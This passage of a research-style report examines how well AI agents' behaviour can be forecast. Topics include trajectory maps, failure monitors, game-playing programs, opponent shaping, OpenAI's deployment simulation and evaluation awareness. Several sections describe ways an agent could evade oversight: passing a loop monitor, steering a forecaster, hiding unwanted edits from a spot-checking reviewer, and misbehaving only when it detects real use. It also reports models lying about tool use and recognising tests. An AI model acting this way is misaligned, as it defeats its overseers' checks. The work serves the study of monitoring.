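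Suppose the recorded traces contain three actions. Agent A gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, whose base-2 logarithms are −1, −2 and −2. Subtracting their average leaves 0.67, −0.33 and −0.33, which are A's coordinates on the map. Agent B gives probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, so its coordinates are −0.33, 0.67 and −0.33. The distance between A and B is the square root of the average squared difference, or about 0.82. Agent C gives each action half the probability that A does (0.25, 0.125 and 0.125) and has the same coordinates as A.

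Subtracting the average removes each agent's overall level of confidence, and doing so made the map more accurate in the experiments. The drawback in the example is that Agent C must put the rest of its probability on actions that the traces don't contain, and the map doesn't show what those actions are.

The distance is meant to estimate the *trajectory divergence*, which is the extra log loss, over a whole run, from forecasting one agent with the probabilities of another. For very similar agents, measured in natural-log units, this is roughly

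divergence ≈ (average number of actions per run / 2) × distance²

Fujikawa and colleagues prove limits on the error of this estimate, but only for agents that have nearly the same action probabilities and reach situations like those in the recorded traces. Most pairs of models don't meet these conditions, so the researchers ran eight models on the same household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulator, and measured the divergence of all 28 pairs directly. The map put the pairs in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.95, but in the median case it overestimated the divergence by a factor of 7.5. A forecaster can use the map to find the closest known agent, but not to calculate how many bits they would lose by relying on that agent's record.

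In a larger experiment, Fujikawa and colleagues placed 100 open-weight models on a map made from 500 traces that two of the models had generated. They then predicted each model's success rate from the measured success rates of the other 99. On new ALFWorld tasks, the predictions had a typical error of 9 percentage points and a correlation of 0.88 with the true rates, compared with 0.63 for predictions based on model size. On a test of tool use, the correlation was 0.69 for the map and 0.48 for size. On web-page tasks, however, size was the better predictor, with a correlation of 0.64 compared with 0.56 for the best prediction from the map alone.

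Success rates don't show which actions an agent takes, so the researchers also compared action sequences. In one ALFWorld task, four of the five models nearest to Google's gemma4-31b on the map took the same short route as it did, while three of the five models closest to it in size took longer routes. Across ALFWorld, neighbours on the map acted more alike than models with similar success rates or sizes, even when the neighbours came from different model families. The strength of this similarity varied with the environment.

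The method avoids running the new agent, but it needs the probabilities that the agent assigns to actions other agents took. An ordinary log shows only what an agent did, and a service that returns only text can't supply those probabilities. Predicting success rates also requires running the other models first.

Each point on the map represents a model together with its *harness*, the software that manages the model's history and planning. Adding a component to the harness moves the point. For a given model, the movements caused by several components roughly add up, though how closely depends on the component and the environment. Researchers could use the distances between points to compare the effect of changing the harness with that of changing the model, a comparison that the experiments on tau2-bench didn't allow.

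### Agents with no forecast to react to

None of the observed agents had a reason or a chance to respond to the forecaster. The agents in the logs had finished their work before anyone built a state machine from the logs. The scripted agents could not receive a forecast, and the people who acted out scripts gained nothing by being hard to predict. Levy and colleagues reran their models without showing them any forecast, and the models on the map only assigned probabilities to past actions. The low losses therefore apply when nothing relevant has changed, and some of the transfer tests extend them to changed environments.

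The state-machine experiments come closest to using a forecast on an agent. Cho and colleagues designed a monitor that flags a run as likely to fail when the agent keeps looping. On SWE-agent it caught 95.5% of failing runs, on average about a third of the way through, and 85.9% of the runs it flagged did fail. Since 84.3% of all runs failed, flagging every run would have been almost as precise. They simulated the monitor on finished traces, so it never stopped an agent and the agents could not react to it.

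A developer using the monitor might stop the flagged runs and train the next version of the agent on the rest. That version could learn to avoid the loops that trigger the monitor, even if it got no better at its task. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that a trace can pass as normal if its actions follow one another in the usual pattern. An agent under pressure to pass could therefore change what it writes in each edit while keeping the same sequence of action labels.

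These datasets can't show how likely an agent is to react to a forecast, because they contain only runs in which the agent couldn't see one. Detecting a reaction requires comparing such runs with runs in which the agent could see a forecast.

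## Experiments with opponents that adapt

Unlike the agents in those datasets, a player in a guessing game such as matching pennies or rock-paper-scissors loses rounds by being predictable. Each player forecasts the other's moves, and each has a reason to change its play once the other has found a pattern in it. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who picks among the three moves at random, with equal probability, breaks even on average against any opponent. To do better, a player has to predict the opponent and act on the prediction, which creates a pattern that the opponent can look for in turn.

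### Guessing machines and program contests

In the early 1950s, the engineer D. W. Hagelbarger built a machine at Bell Labs that played matching pennies against people and won more often than it lost. Claude Shannon, who also worked there, then built a simpler one. Shannon's machine distinguished eight situations, based on whether the person had won or lost each of the last two rounds and whether they had switched sides in between. For each situation, it recorded whether the person had next repeated or switched the last two times that situation arose. If they had done the same thing both times, the machine predicted that they would do it again. Otherwise it chose at random.

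Darse Billings of the University of Alberta ran two rock-paper-scissors contests for computer programs, in 1999 and 2000. Billings (1999) told entrants that their programs had to predict an opponent that was trying to predict them. Every program played a 1,000-round match against every other, and its score in each match was rounds won minus rounds lost. A program could use the full record of the current match but nothing that identified its opponent.

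Billings included some deliberately weak programs. Against one that always plays rock, a good predictor wins almost all 1,000 rounds, while a random player wins about as many as it loses. Bozsolik explains in *Opponent Modelling in RoShamBo* that this is why the random program finished in the middle of the ranking. Another weak program played a fixed sequence in which every short combination of moves occurs exactly once. It did surprisingly well, probably because a sequence that never repeats a combination misleads programs that look for repeated patterns. Its moves were all fixed in advance, as in the scripted traces that defeat Legg's predictors.

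### How Iocaine Powder worked

Dan Egnor's program Iocaine Powder won the 1999 contest. Boing Boing (2002) reports that it came first in all 25 runs of the open competition. Its main tool was *history matching*, which searches the record for an earlier stretch of play that looks like the latest one. In an example from Lu's *Rock paper scissors algorithms* (2011), the last six moves are rock, paper, scissors, rock, paper, rock. The same six moves occur earlier in the match, followed by scissors, so the program predicts scissors and plays rock.

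If history matching predicts rock, for example, an opponent that uses the same method can work out this prediction and counter it. Iocaine Powder allowed for that by considering several replies to each prediction.

| Assumption about the opponent | Opponent's move | Iocaine Powder's reply |
|---|---|---|
| It continues its pattern | Rock | Paper |
| It expects paper and counters it | Scissors | Rock |
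| It expects rock and counters it | Paper | Scissors |

A fourth level of reasoning leads back to paper, so three levels are enough. Iocaine Powder also predicts its own next move from its own record, in case the opponent is using history matching against it, and derives three more replies from that prediction. If the prediction is rock, the opponent should play paper, so Iocaine Powder's first reply is scissors. The other two replies come from two further levels, as before.

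When the program predicts a single move for each side, two of these six replies are rock, two are paper and two are scissors, so reasoning about what the opponent might expect doesn't narrow the choice. Iocaine Powder calculated how well each reply would have done so far in the match and used the most successful. It chose between its prediction methods in the same way, and these also included finding the opponent's most frequent move. It varied how much of the past to count, comparing results over the last 10, 100 or 1,000 rounds, so that it could follow an opponent that changed its play.

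The higher levels assume that the opponent has a goal, which is to win. But the program acted on that assumption only while the record supported it. Against an opponent that ignored Iocaine Powder and followed a simple habit, the lowest level would be the most successful, so the program would use it.

The program could also play randomly. If an opponent anticipated the moves of every other method, those methods' scores would fall below zero while the score for random play stayed near zero, so the program would switch to random play. This limited further losses but didn't recover earlier ones. Bozsolik points out that the program did nothing else to disguise its play, so a program written specifically to beat it would probably succeed.

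Egnor's Iocaine Powder finished third in the 2000 contest, even though its source code was already public. The winner, Andrzej Nagorko's Greenberg, extended Iocaine Powder's approach with more ways of matching the history of play. In *Playing Iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors with an Evolutionary Algorithm* (2019), Bédard-Couture and Kharma found that a program closely related to Iocaine Powder ranked second in an online contest that had been running since 2011, while the best neural network ranked 39th.

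### Measuring gains and exposure

*Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) turned 43 of the contest programs into a standard test. The test measures how well a player exploits others by its average score over 1,000 rounds against a randomly chosen program from the set, and how far others can exploit the player by the average score of the program that does best against it. The overall score is the first figure minus the second.

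| Player | Average gain | Loss to its worst opponent | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberg | 288.15 | 3.65 | 284.50 |
| Iocaine Powder | 255.00 | 5.00 | 250.00 |
| PopRL, a neural network trained on the 43 programs | 258.00 | 10.98 | 247.02 |
| Chinchilla 70B, a language model | 201.00 | 45.80 | 155.20 |
| Best low-regret learner | 164.77 | 16.27 | 148.51 |
| Phasenbot, second in the 1999 contest | 232.25 | 111.71 | 120.54 |
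| Random play | 0.00 | 9.31 | −9.31 |
| Always rock | −610.20 | 1,000.00 | −1,610.20 |

Random play cannot be exploited, but it still has a loss of 9.31 because the measure is the largest of 43 noisy averages. PopRL's loss of 10.98 is therefore close to that of an unexploitable player. The two measures also rank players differently. Phasenbot gained more than Chinchilla on average but lost more than twice as much to its worst opponent.

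Chinchilla had no training on the game. Lanctot and colleagues gave it the rules and the record of the match, took the opponent's move to which it gave the highest probability, and played the move that beats that one. The smallest model in the same family, with 400 million parameters against Chinchilla's 70 billion, scored −212.9 overall. Prediction of opponents' moves from the record therefore improved greatly with model size.

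A low measured loss is evidence only about the opponents in the set, and Chinchilla's loss of 45.80 badly understates how much another opponent could win from it. Its replies involved no randomness, so an opponent with a copy of the model and its prompt could calculate every move in advance and win all 1,000 rounds. None of the 43 programs could do this. The measure was too low even for the contest programs. When Lanctot and colleagues trained eight learning algorithms against each one separately, the most successful learner won 420.3 on average, compared with 316.1 for the best existing program.

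The low-regret learner chose between fixed moves and simple rules such as "beat the opponent's last move", favouring whichever had done well. Lanctot and colleagues also tried versions that learned separately for each recent history. With one round of history, the gain was 178.08 and the worst loss 91.32; with two, the gain fell slightly to 171.46 and the worst loss rose to 155.39. Longer histories improved forecasts on finished logs of coding agents, but when an opponent looks for patterns, a player that responds to more of the history gives that opponent more to exploit.

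The researchers also trained neural networks to predict the programs' moves without playing against them. For each program, they trained a network on its games against all the others to predict its next move from the last 20 rounds. Accuracy for the contest entrants ranged from 48% to 94%, compared with 33% for guessing. Programs designed to be unpredictable to their opponents were still quite predictable to an onlooker. As in Foster and Young's account of matching pennies, the onlooker's forecasts had no effect on play.

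A harder version of the experiment used one network for all programs and tested it on some it had never seen. When the network had trained on both players, it predicted 69.1% of moves correctly. Accuracy fell to 67.4% when only the opponent was unfamiliar, and to 57.8% when only the program being predicted was unfamiliar. Training on other agents therefore still helped the network predict a new one, though much less than training on that agent itself.

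A forecaster that acts on its predictions also does worse against programs it hasn't trained on. Lanctot and colleagues trained a network to win as much as possible against 33 of the programs, and it scored 120 to 130 against the remaining ten. When it trained on all 43, it scored about 220 against them.

### Language models as players

*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) tested six models at rock-paper-scissors: GPT-4o and o1 from OpenAI, Claude 3.5 and Claude 3.7 from Anthropic, and DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. Each played 50 rounds against every other model and against itself. A win with rock was worth more than other wins, so the equilibrium strategy was to play paper half the time and rock and scissors a quarter each. Researchers could therefore distinguish a player that had worked out the equilibrium from one that randomised evenly.

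In 63 of 126 model runs, the next move depended significantly on whether the model had just won, lost or tied, as it did for 36 of 90 people in an earlier experiment. At the usual 5% significance level, independent random play would produce about six such runs in 126. Some of the dependence may come from models trying to exploit a pattern in the opponent's play, so it doesn't prove that they were unable to randomise. Zheng and colleagues also cite 2024 work by Haag and Kruse in which models playing matching pennies kept favouring one side unless the prompt told them to randomise.

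The models also played two simple bots. The first bot repeated its move after a win, and after a loss it switched to the move that beats its previous one. The second bot repeated its move after a loss, and after a win it switched to the move that its previous one beats. The table shows rounds won minus rounds lost, averaged over matches.

| Player | Against the first bot | Against the second bot |
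|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.33 | −6.33 |
| o1 | 5.33 | −6.00 |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.00 | −1.00 |
| Claude 3.7 | 6.00 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −3.67 | −5.67 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7.00 | −20.33 |
| Average of the six models | 4.50 | −6.44 |
| People | 2.01 | 6.42 |

If a bot follows its rule strictly, a player who has worked out the rule wins every round after its first win. No model came close to this. Five of the six lost on average to the second bot, which was not designed to predict their moves. Many of the smaller differences may be due to chance, because a random player's result in a 50-round match typically varies by about six rounds in either direction. GPT-4o's win over the first bot and DeepSeek-R1's loss to the second therefore stand out most.

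People did better than the models against the second bot, but this may be due to habit rather than better prediction. That bot repeats a move after losing with it, so a player who wins once can keep winning with the same move. Zheng and colleagues note that people tend to repeat winning moves anyway. Against the first bot, where that habit doesn't work, people won by only about two rounds.

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each had 24 players, a mixture of language models and ten classic strategies such as tit-for-tat. Strategies that did well in one phase had more copies in the next. After each round, a match had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending, depending on the tournament, and no match lasted more than 30 rounds. The models saw the payoffs, the chance of the match ending and the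 history of the match, and gave a reason for each move.

Payne and Alloui-Cros found that models from different companies had distinct "strategic fingerprints". Google's Gemini models (1.5 Flash and 2.5 Flash) exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against those that defected. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini cooperated much more, even where this badly hurt their results, and died out in one tournament that Gemini dominated. Claude 3 Haiku, which played in only one tournament, was the most likely to resume cooperation after the other player had defected.

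A stable fingerprint would help a behaviour-based forecaster, which could measure how often a model cooperates after each outcome and apply those rates to the next match. The tournaments didn't test such forecasts, and the researchers ran each main combination of models and ending probability only once. One of the classic players did forecast its opponents, by assigning probabilities to four simple strategies and updating them with Bayes' rule. It then played the best reply to the most likely one. Payne and Alloui-Cros report that it did well throughout, even though a language model doesn't have to follow any of the four.

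A model's fingerprint may also depend on how the game is described. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large play ten-round prisoner's dilemmas in English and Vietnamese. They trained a classifier to recognise four standard strategies and used it to label the models' play. The labels differed between models and between languages, and the wording sometimes affected them as much as the choice of model did. A forecaster with a record of a model's play in English might therefore need new measurements to predict its play in another language.

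### A forecast that confirms itself

*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Das and Dube, 2026) examined how a model forms its view of an opponent. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small open reasoning model, played 250 prisoner's dilemma games of 30 rounds each. Each opponent always cooperated, always defected, chose at random, played tit-for-tat, or cooperated until the model first defected and then defected in every later round. Das and Dube showed the model only the last ten rounds and did not tell it which opponent it had. They stopped its reasoning after each sentence and asked it which kind of opponent it was facing.

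The model made few mistakes against opponents that always did the same thing, but against tit-for-tat it ended almost half the rounds with the wrong answer. In 94.6% of those rounds, it had reached the right answer earlier in its reasoning and then abandoned it. Its reasoning also contained fewer expressions of doubt as a game went on, whether or not its answers were right.

The model's own moves contributed to its error. If it predicted defection and therefore defected, tit-for-tat defected in the next round. After ten rounds of this, the visible record was the same as one from an opponent that always defects. The forecast had led to moves that produced evidence for it, as a performative forecast can, although the opponent never saw the forecast. The model could have distinguished the two opponents by cooperating once and checking whether the opponent cooperated in the next round.

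Das and Dube used opponents with fixed rules, so their experiment doesn't test whether a model detects that an opponent is predicting it. The other experiments with language models don't isolate this either. Zheng and colleagues matched models against one another, and Payne and Alloui-Cros asked models to explain their choices, which they often did by discussing the opponent's likely strategy. But neither study compared a model's play against a forecaster with its play against an otherwise identical opponent that wasn't forecasting. Researchers could easily run this comparison by taking the forecaster's replies in half the matches from a different match.

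### Steering an opponent that learns

Besides avoiding a learner's predictions, an agent can choose its actions so that the learner comes to behave in a way that benefits the agent. Researchers call this *opponent shaping*. Early methods required the shaping agent to know its opponent's learning rule, but in later ones the agent learned from experience how its actions changed the opponent's behaviour.

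In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) applied the idea to two copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. The copies played 20-round games and were trained by reinforcement learning, which makes actions that led to higher payoffs more likely. One copy, the learner, updated its weights after every game to increase its payoff in that game and treated its opponent as a fixed part of the environment. The other, the *shaper*, updated its weights only after five successive games, to increase its total payoff over all five. It could therefore benefit from accepting a lower payoff in an early game if this changed how the learner played later ones.

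The shaper had no access to the learner's weights. Its prompt contained the previous round's moves and a running count of outcomes, such as how often both players had cooperated. The researchers trained five pairs from different random starting points in each setting and had each pair play 100 games.

When both copies were ordinary learners, they ended up defecting against each other in the prisoner's dilemma, with an average payoff of 1 per round. When a shaper replaced one of them, play moved to outcomes that favoured the shaper. Garcia Segura and colleagues found the same in matching pennies and in chicken, a game in which each player wants the other to give way. In matching pennies, a player can gain on average only if the other's moves are predictable, so the shaper must have led the learner into predictable play. When the copies' interests were more closely aligned, shaping increased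 cooperation and both copies' payoffs.

A forecaster that refits after every batch of new traces is in a similar position to the learner. If the observed agent benefits from a particular forecasting error, it can act in ways that teach the forecaster to make that error. An agent can exploit a low-regret learner in this way too, as the EXP3 example showed. But the shaper learned to do this by training against a learner whose updates it could influence many times. The experiment shows that a small language model can learn to steer another, but not that models do so without such training.

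### Using a forecast that the opponent may overturn

A forecaster with a good record of an adaptive opponent has to decide how much to rely on it. In matching pennies with a stake of 1, suppose the forecaster wins if the coins match and the record says that the opponent shows heads 70% of the time. If the forecaster shows heads with probability q and the opponent does so with probability h, the forecaster's expected payoff per round is

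(2q − 1)(2h − 1)

Always showing heads earns an average of 0.4 per round if the forecast holds, but loses 1 if the opponent has noticed and switched to tails. Showing heads 60% of the time earns only 0.08 on average if the forecast holds, but its average loss is at most 0.2. Choosing by a fair coin toss averages zero in both cases.

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) proposed a method for choosing between such strategies, the *restricted Nash response*. The forecaster assumes that the opponent follows the forecast with probability w and otherwise plays whatever would hurt the forecaster most. It then calculates the strategy that does best under this assumption. For q of at least one half, the expected payoff in the example is

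w × 0.4 × (2q − 1) − (1 − w)(2q − 1) = (2q − 1)(1.4w − 1)

| Forecaster shows heads | Forecast holds | Worst case | w = 0.8 | w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% of the time | 0.08 | −0.20 | 0.024 | −0.032 |
| Always | 0.40 | −1.00 | 0.12 | −0.16 |

If w is above 1/1.4, or about 71%, the best strategy is always to show heads. Below that, the best strategy is to toss a fair coin. Showing heads 60% of the time is a best choice only when w is exactly 1/1.4. The strategy switches abruptly in matching pennies because every gain brings a proportional increase in risk. In larger games such as poker, which Johanson and colleagues studied, the restricted Nash response changes more gradually with w, and a forecaster can often give up a little of its gain to avoid much of the risk. PopRL uses a similar idea. During training, its opponent was sometimes one of the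 43 programs and sometimes another copy of PopRL that was learning to beat it.

In this method, the forecaster has to choose w, the probability that the record still applies now that the opponent can react. The 70% in the forecast comes from the record, but the record can't be used to estimate w because it was made before the opponent could react.

Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015) asked when a player can exploit an opponent at no risk. They call a strategy for a repeated game *safe* if its expected total payoff is at least what equilibrium play would guarantee, whatever the opponent does. In matching pennies, the only safe strategy is to toss a fair coin every round, even after winning earlier rounds by luck. Suppose the forecaster tosses a coin in the first round and, if it wins, shows heads in the second. An opponent that knows this shows tails in the second round, and the forecaster's expected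 total is −0.5.

Safe exploitation becomes possible if the opponent can make a mistake that lowers its expected payoff even against equilibrium play. Ganzfried and Sandholm call such a mistake a *gift*. Suppose the opponent could also forfeit a round and lose 0.5 to the forecaster. After one forfeit, the forecaster has an expected gain of 0.5 that did not come from luck. It can then show heads 75% of the time in the next round, where the worst expected loss is 0.5, and still break even overall in the worst case. If the 70% forecast holds, it gains an extra 0.2 on average.

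A forecaster willing to accept a limited loss can do much better in a long game. One of the organiser's own programs in the 1999 contest switched permanently to random play once it had lost 4% overall, or 40 over 1,000 rounds. The same rule works in matching pennies, where the forecaster always shows heads until it is 40 behind, then tosses a fair coin for the rest of the game. If the forecast holds, it earns about 400 over 1,000 rounds and almost never reaches the limit. If the opponent always shows tails, it loses 40 and then breaks even on average. Showing heads 60% of the time throughout would earn 80 in the first case and lose 200 in the second.

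An opponent could let the forecaster build up a lead and then take it back. The forecaster can limit this by measuring the 40 from its highest total so far instead of from zero.

### From small games to open-ended work

These experimental results apply to games with two or three moves, known payoffs and an outcome after every round. Lanctot and colleagues therefore limit their benchmark to rock-paper-scissors and say other games would need their own sets of opponents.

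A player can choose moves at random in rock-paper-scissors without being at a disadvantage, because no move is inherently better than another. A coding agent fixing a bug would do its job badly if it chose among all possible edits at random, because far fewer of them would work. Results from the games therefore probably overstate how easily a working agent could evade predictions of its actions on its main task. They are a better guide to choices that make little difference to the task, such as which of several files to put an unwanted change in.

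Suppose such an agent makes one unwanted change in one of ten files, and a reviewer can check only one file. Based on the agent's record, the forecast is a 70% chance that the change will be in file A. Always checking A catches 70% of the changes if the forecast holds and none if the agent learns to avoid A. Checking a random file catches 10% in either case. If the reviewer checks A half the time and otherwise picks one of the ten at random, they catch 40% if the forecast holds and 5% if the agent avoids A.

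This calculation carries over from the games because the reviewer knows the options and what counts as success. In much open-ended work, neither is clear. The forecaster may not have thought of the action the agent takes, and may never learn that a forecast was wrong. Iocaine Powder could drop a failing method after a few rounds because every round had a visible winner. But a reviewer who checks one file in ten would see no sign of failure if the agent moved its changes to the other nine.

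The limit of 40 lost rounds also works only because each round has the same small stake. If a single missed action could do more harm than a thousand correct forecasts prevent, a reviewer who waited for losses before switching to random checks would switch too late. The reviewer would have to make some checks at random from the start and accept catching fewer of the changes the record predicts.

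## Forecasts checked against deployed AI systems

A company that releases a chatbot can predict before release how often the new model will misbehave, then count afterwards how often it does. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for OpenAI's GPT-5 series in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases (GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026. The researchers were assessing their own employer's models, and outsiders can't see the conversations they used.

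### Simulating a release

Their method, *deployment simulation*, starts with a conversation between a user and the old model. The researchers cut it off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply. A separate grading model marks whether the reply falls into any of 20 categories of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or invented tool results. The share of replies in each category is the forecast for that category. After release, the researchers run the same grading model on the new model's real conversations and compare the resulting rates with the forecasts.

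Deployment simulation is a behaviour-based forecast because no step requires assumptions about the model's goals. It differs from a state machine built from logs, which predicts actions from earlier actions. Deployment simulation takes only the situations from the old record and runs the new model in them to see how it acts. The forecast therefore relies on users bringing similar conversations to the new model, but not on the new model behaving like the old one.

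The same grader produces both rates, so any mistake it makes equally often before and after release won't show up as a forecasting error. The comparison also excludes business customers, developers who use OpenAI's API, and conversations with attached files.

Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, when the model was already in use but nobody on the team had looked at the outcomes. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are retrospective.

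### Predicting the direction of change

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with tests built from real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave, across nine categories of prohibited content. In 13 cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%), and the tests did so in 7 (54%).

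Three of the six wrong predictions from the difficult prompts concerned extremist content. No model produced any on those prompts, so the tests indicated no direction, and the researchers counted all three predictions as wrong. Excluding the extremism cases, the scores are 9 out of 10 and 7 out of 10, with the difficult prompts scoring lower. Across all 27 cases, including those with small changes, the scores are 20 and 16.

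Tests on difficult prompts are also a poor guide to how common a behaviour will be in real use. GPT-5.4 produced hateful content in 5.7% of its replies to difficult prompts, but in only 0.039% of its replies in real use. In the GPT-5.6 system card, a report on the model's safety tests, OpenAI warns that error rates on such prompts don't represent average traffic.

Forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 20 categories and three releases. But some categories are over a hundred times as common as others, so any forecast that ranks them roughly correctly will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

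### The forecast that nothing will change

The second forecast, the *previous-rate forecast*, is the simplest behaviour-based forecast. It assumes the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. The table gives some of the rates for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies. "Calculator hacking" means that the model uses the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search.

| Category | Previous rate (GPT-5.2) | Simulation's forecast | Real rate (GPT-5.4) |
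|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation was closer than the previous rate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average log loss was slightly worse. Both had a median error of about a factor of 1.5. The simulation's largest error was a 21-fold underestimate of calculator hacking, whereas the previous rate was never wrong by much more than a factor of five.

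Common categories dominate the log loss, so a few of them decided the result. Without the fabricated-facts category, the simulation would have had the lower average loss. The researchers' statistical test did not support their hypothesis that the simulation would do better overall (p = 0.66).

The simulation was more accurate than the previous-rate forecast in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the 9 where it had changed less. Grouping the categories this way favours the simulation in the first group, because the previous-rate forecast was wrong by at least that factor in every category there. It also favours the previous-rate forecast in the second group, where its error was always smaller.

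A developer choosing between the two forecasts can see where they disagree but doesn't yet know which rates will change. The forecasts differed by a factor of at least 1.5 in eight categories, and each forecast was closer to the real rate in four of them.

Extrapolating from old behaviour works well when a release changes little, but it can't reveal a change in the model. Nothing in GPT-5.2's rate of lying about tools indicated that the rate would triple in the new model. The simulation found the increase because it ran the new model, but its imperfect copy of the model's surroundings introduced errors that extrapolating from the previous rate avoided.

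Combining the simulation with the previous model's real rate may improve the forecast. The simulation gave harassment rates of 37.6 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, both far too low, but it correctly predicted little change between them. Scaling GPT-5.2's real rate of 56.0 by the simulated change gives 54.4, which is much closer to GPT-5.4's real rate of 63.4 than the simulation alone. Across the nine categories of prohibited content, the combined forecast is typically off by a factor of 1.4, compared with 1.5 for the simulation and 1.6 for the previous rate. Nine categories from one release are too few to establish that the combination is better.

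### Where the errors came from

Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release to separate two sources of error. The model and the kinds of conversation are the same in that test, so any difference between the simulated and real rates must come from the simulated surroundings. The difference between simulations based on GPT-5.2's conversations and those based on GPT-5.4's shows the effect of changes in how people used the model.

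The largest errors came mostly from imperfect copying of the surroundings. With a perfect copy, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference, which they have since corrected, between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software that served real users.

Changes in users' conversations mattered less in these releases, but a model with new tools could attract very different requests. Rates also varied from week to week while the same model was in use. For the median category, this variation was larger than the change from one release to the next, though updates to the models' instructions may explain some of it. The team suggests using only the most recent conversations.

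Developers may also act on a forecast before release, which can change the behaviour it predicted. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the company has used the simulations to guide fixes and release decisions. If a developer fixes a predicted problem, a low rate of that problem after release doesn't show that the original forecast was wrong.

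### Tool use, outside checks and later releases

Simulation is harder for agents that edit files or send messages, because letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the developer wants to predict. For coding agents, Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools' responses. The imitating model could consult the original run, a copy of the code from the time of that run, a database of past tool responses and read-only network services.

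They then showed a model one real and one simulated ending to the same run and asked which was real. It chose the simulated ending 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% when the simulation had none of those aids. The team had tuned the simulation against this judge model, so a different judge might find differences that this one missed.

Outsiders can try the method on public conversations. Forecasts based on WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024, were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time.

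OpenAI has continued to make such forecasts. Its system card for GPT-5.5 includes estimates of prohibited content on traffic resembling real use. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks produced about half as many serious warnings for GPT-6 Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures test the method only when the developer also publishes the rates observed in deployment, as Williams and colleagues did for GPT-5.4.

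### Recognising a test

A forecast based on tests can also fail if the model detects that it is being tested and changes its behaviour in response. The ability or tendency to detect tests is called *evaluation awareness*.

Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own runs and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of conventional test runs as tests, depending on the kind of test, but only 5.38% of real conversations. The conventional tests often contained obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". OpenAI reports that the model classified 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, about the same as for real ones.

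If an agent used this detector and misbehaved whenever it judged a conversation to be real, it would misbehave in about 95% of real conversations but in no more than about 1% of conventional test runs. Deployment simulation would reveal this misbehaviour, because the agent would treat about 95% of the simulated conversations as real.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works. The researchers therefore searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for thoughts about how it would be monitored or scored. Such thoughts appeared in 62% to 76% of runs in tests for misaligned behaviour, but in as few as 0.84% of runs in other tests, even though the detector recognised nearly all of these as tests. They appeared in 0.12% of real conversations.

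### Behaving differently because of a test

A model's recognition that it is being tested spoils a forecast only if it changes what the model does. The best evidence from 2025 and 2026 indicates that it sometimes does. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes work by Hua and colleagues, who altered a model's internal activity and found that its behaviour moved closer to what it does in deployment. The same paper cautions that attempts to detect test recognition from internal activity may instead detect the format of a prompt.

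Transformer reports that Apollo Research tested GPT-6 Astra before release and found low rates of misbehaviour, but considered this weak evidence about the model's alignment because the model so often recognised tests. It therefore remains unclear whether Astra behaves worse outside tests.

A model may behave differently in tests because it has learned a fragile habit tied to their format, or because doing so serves some objective. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that observers who see only behaviour within the tests can't tell which explanation is right. Either way, a forecast based on those tests would be wrong. Removing the familiar format might stop the habit, but an agent with an objective could look for other clues that it is being tested.

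A test can predict a model's behaviour in deployment even when the model suspects it is being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that a high-stakes task may itself cause this suspicion. If the same tasks come up in deployment, the model will be just as suspicious there.

### Agents that plan around tests

Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, argue that testers should allow for the possibility that a system will recognise tests and plan around them, unless there is strong evidence that it can't. This matters for any system that acts as if it were planning, even if it has no desires or understanding. Volkswagen cars, for example, had software that detected emissions tests and temporarily reduced pollution.

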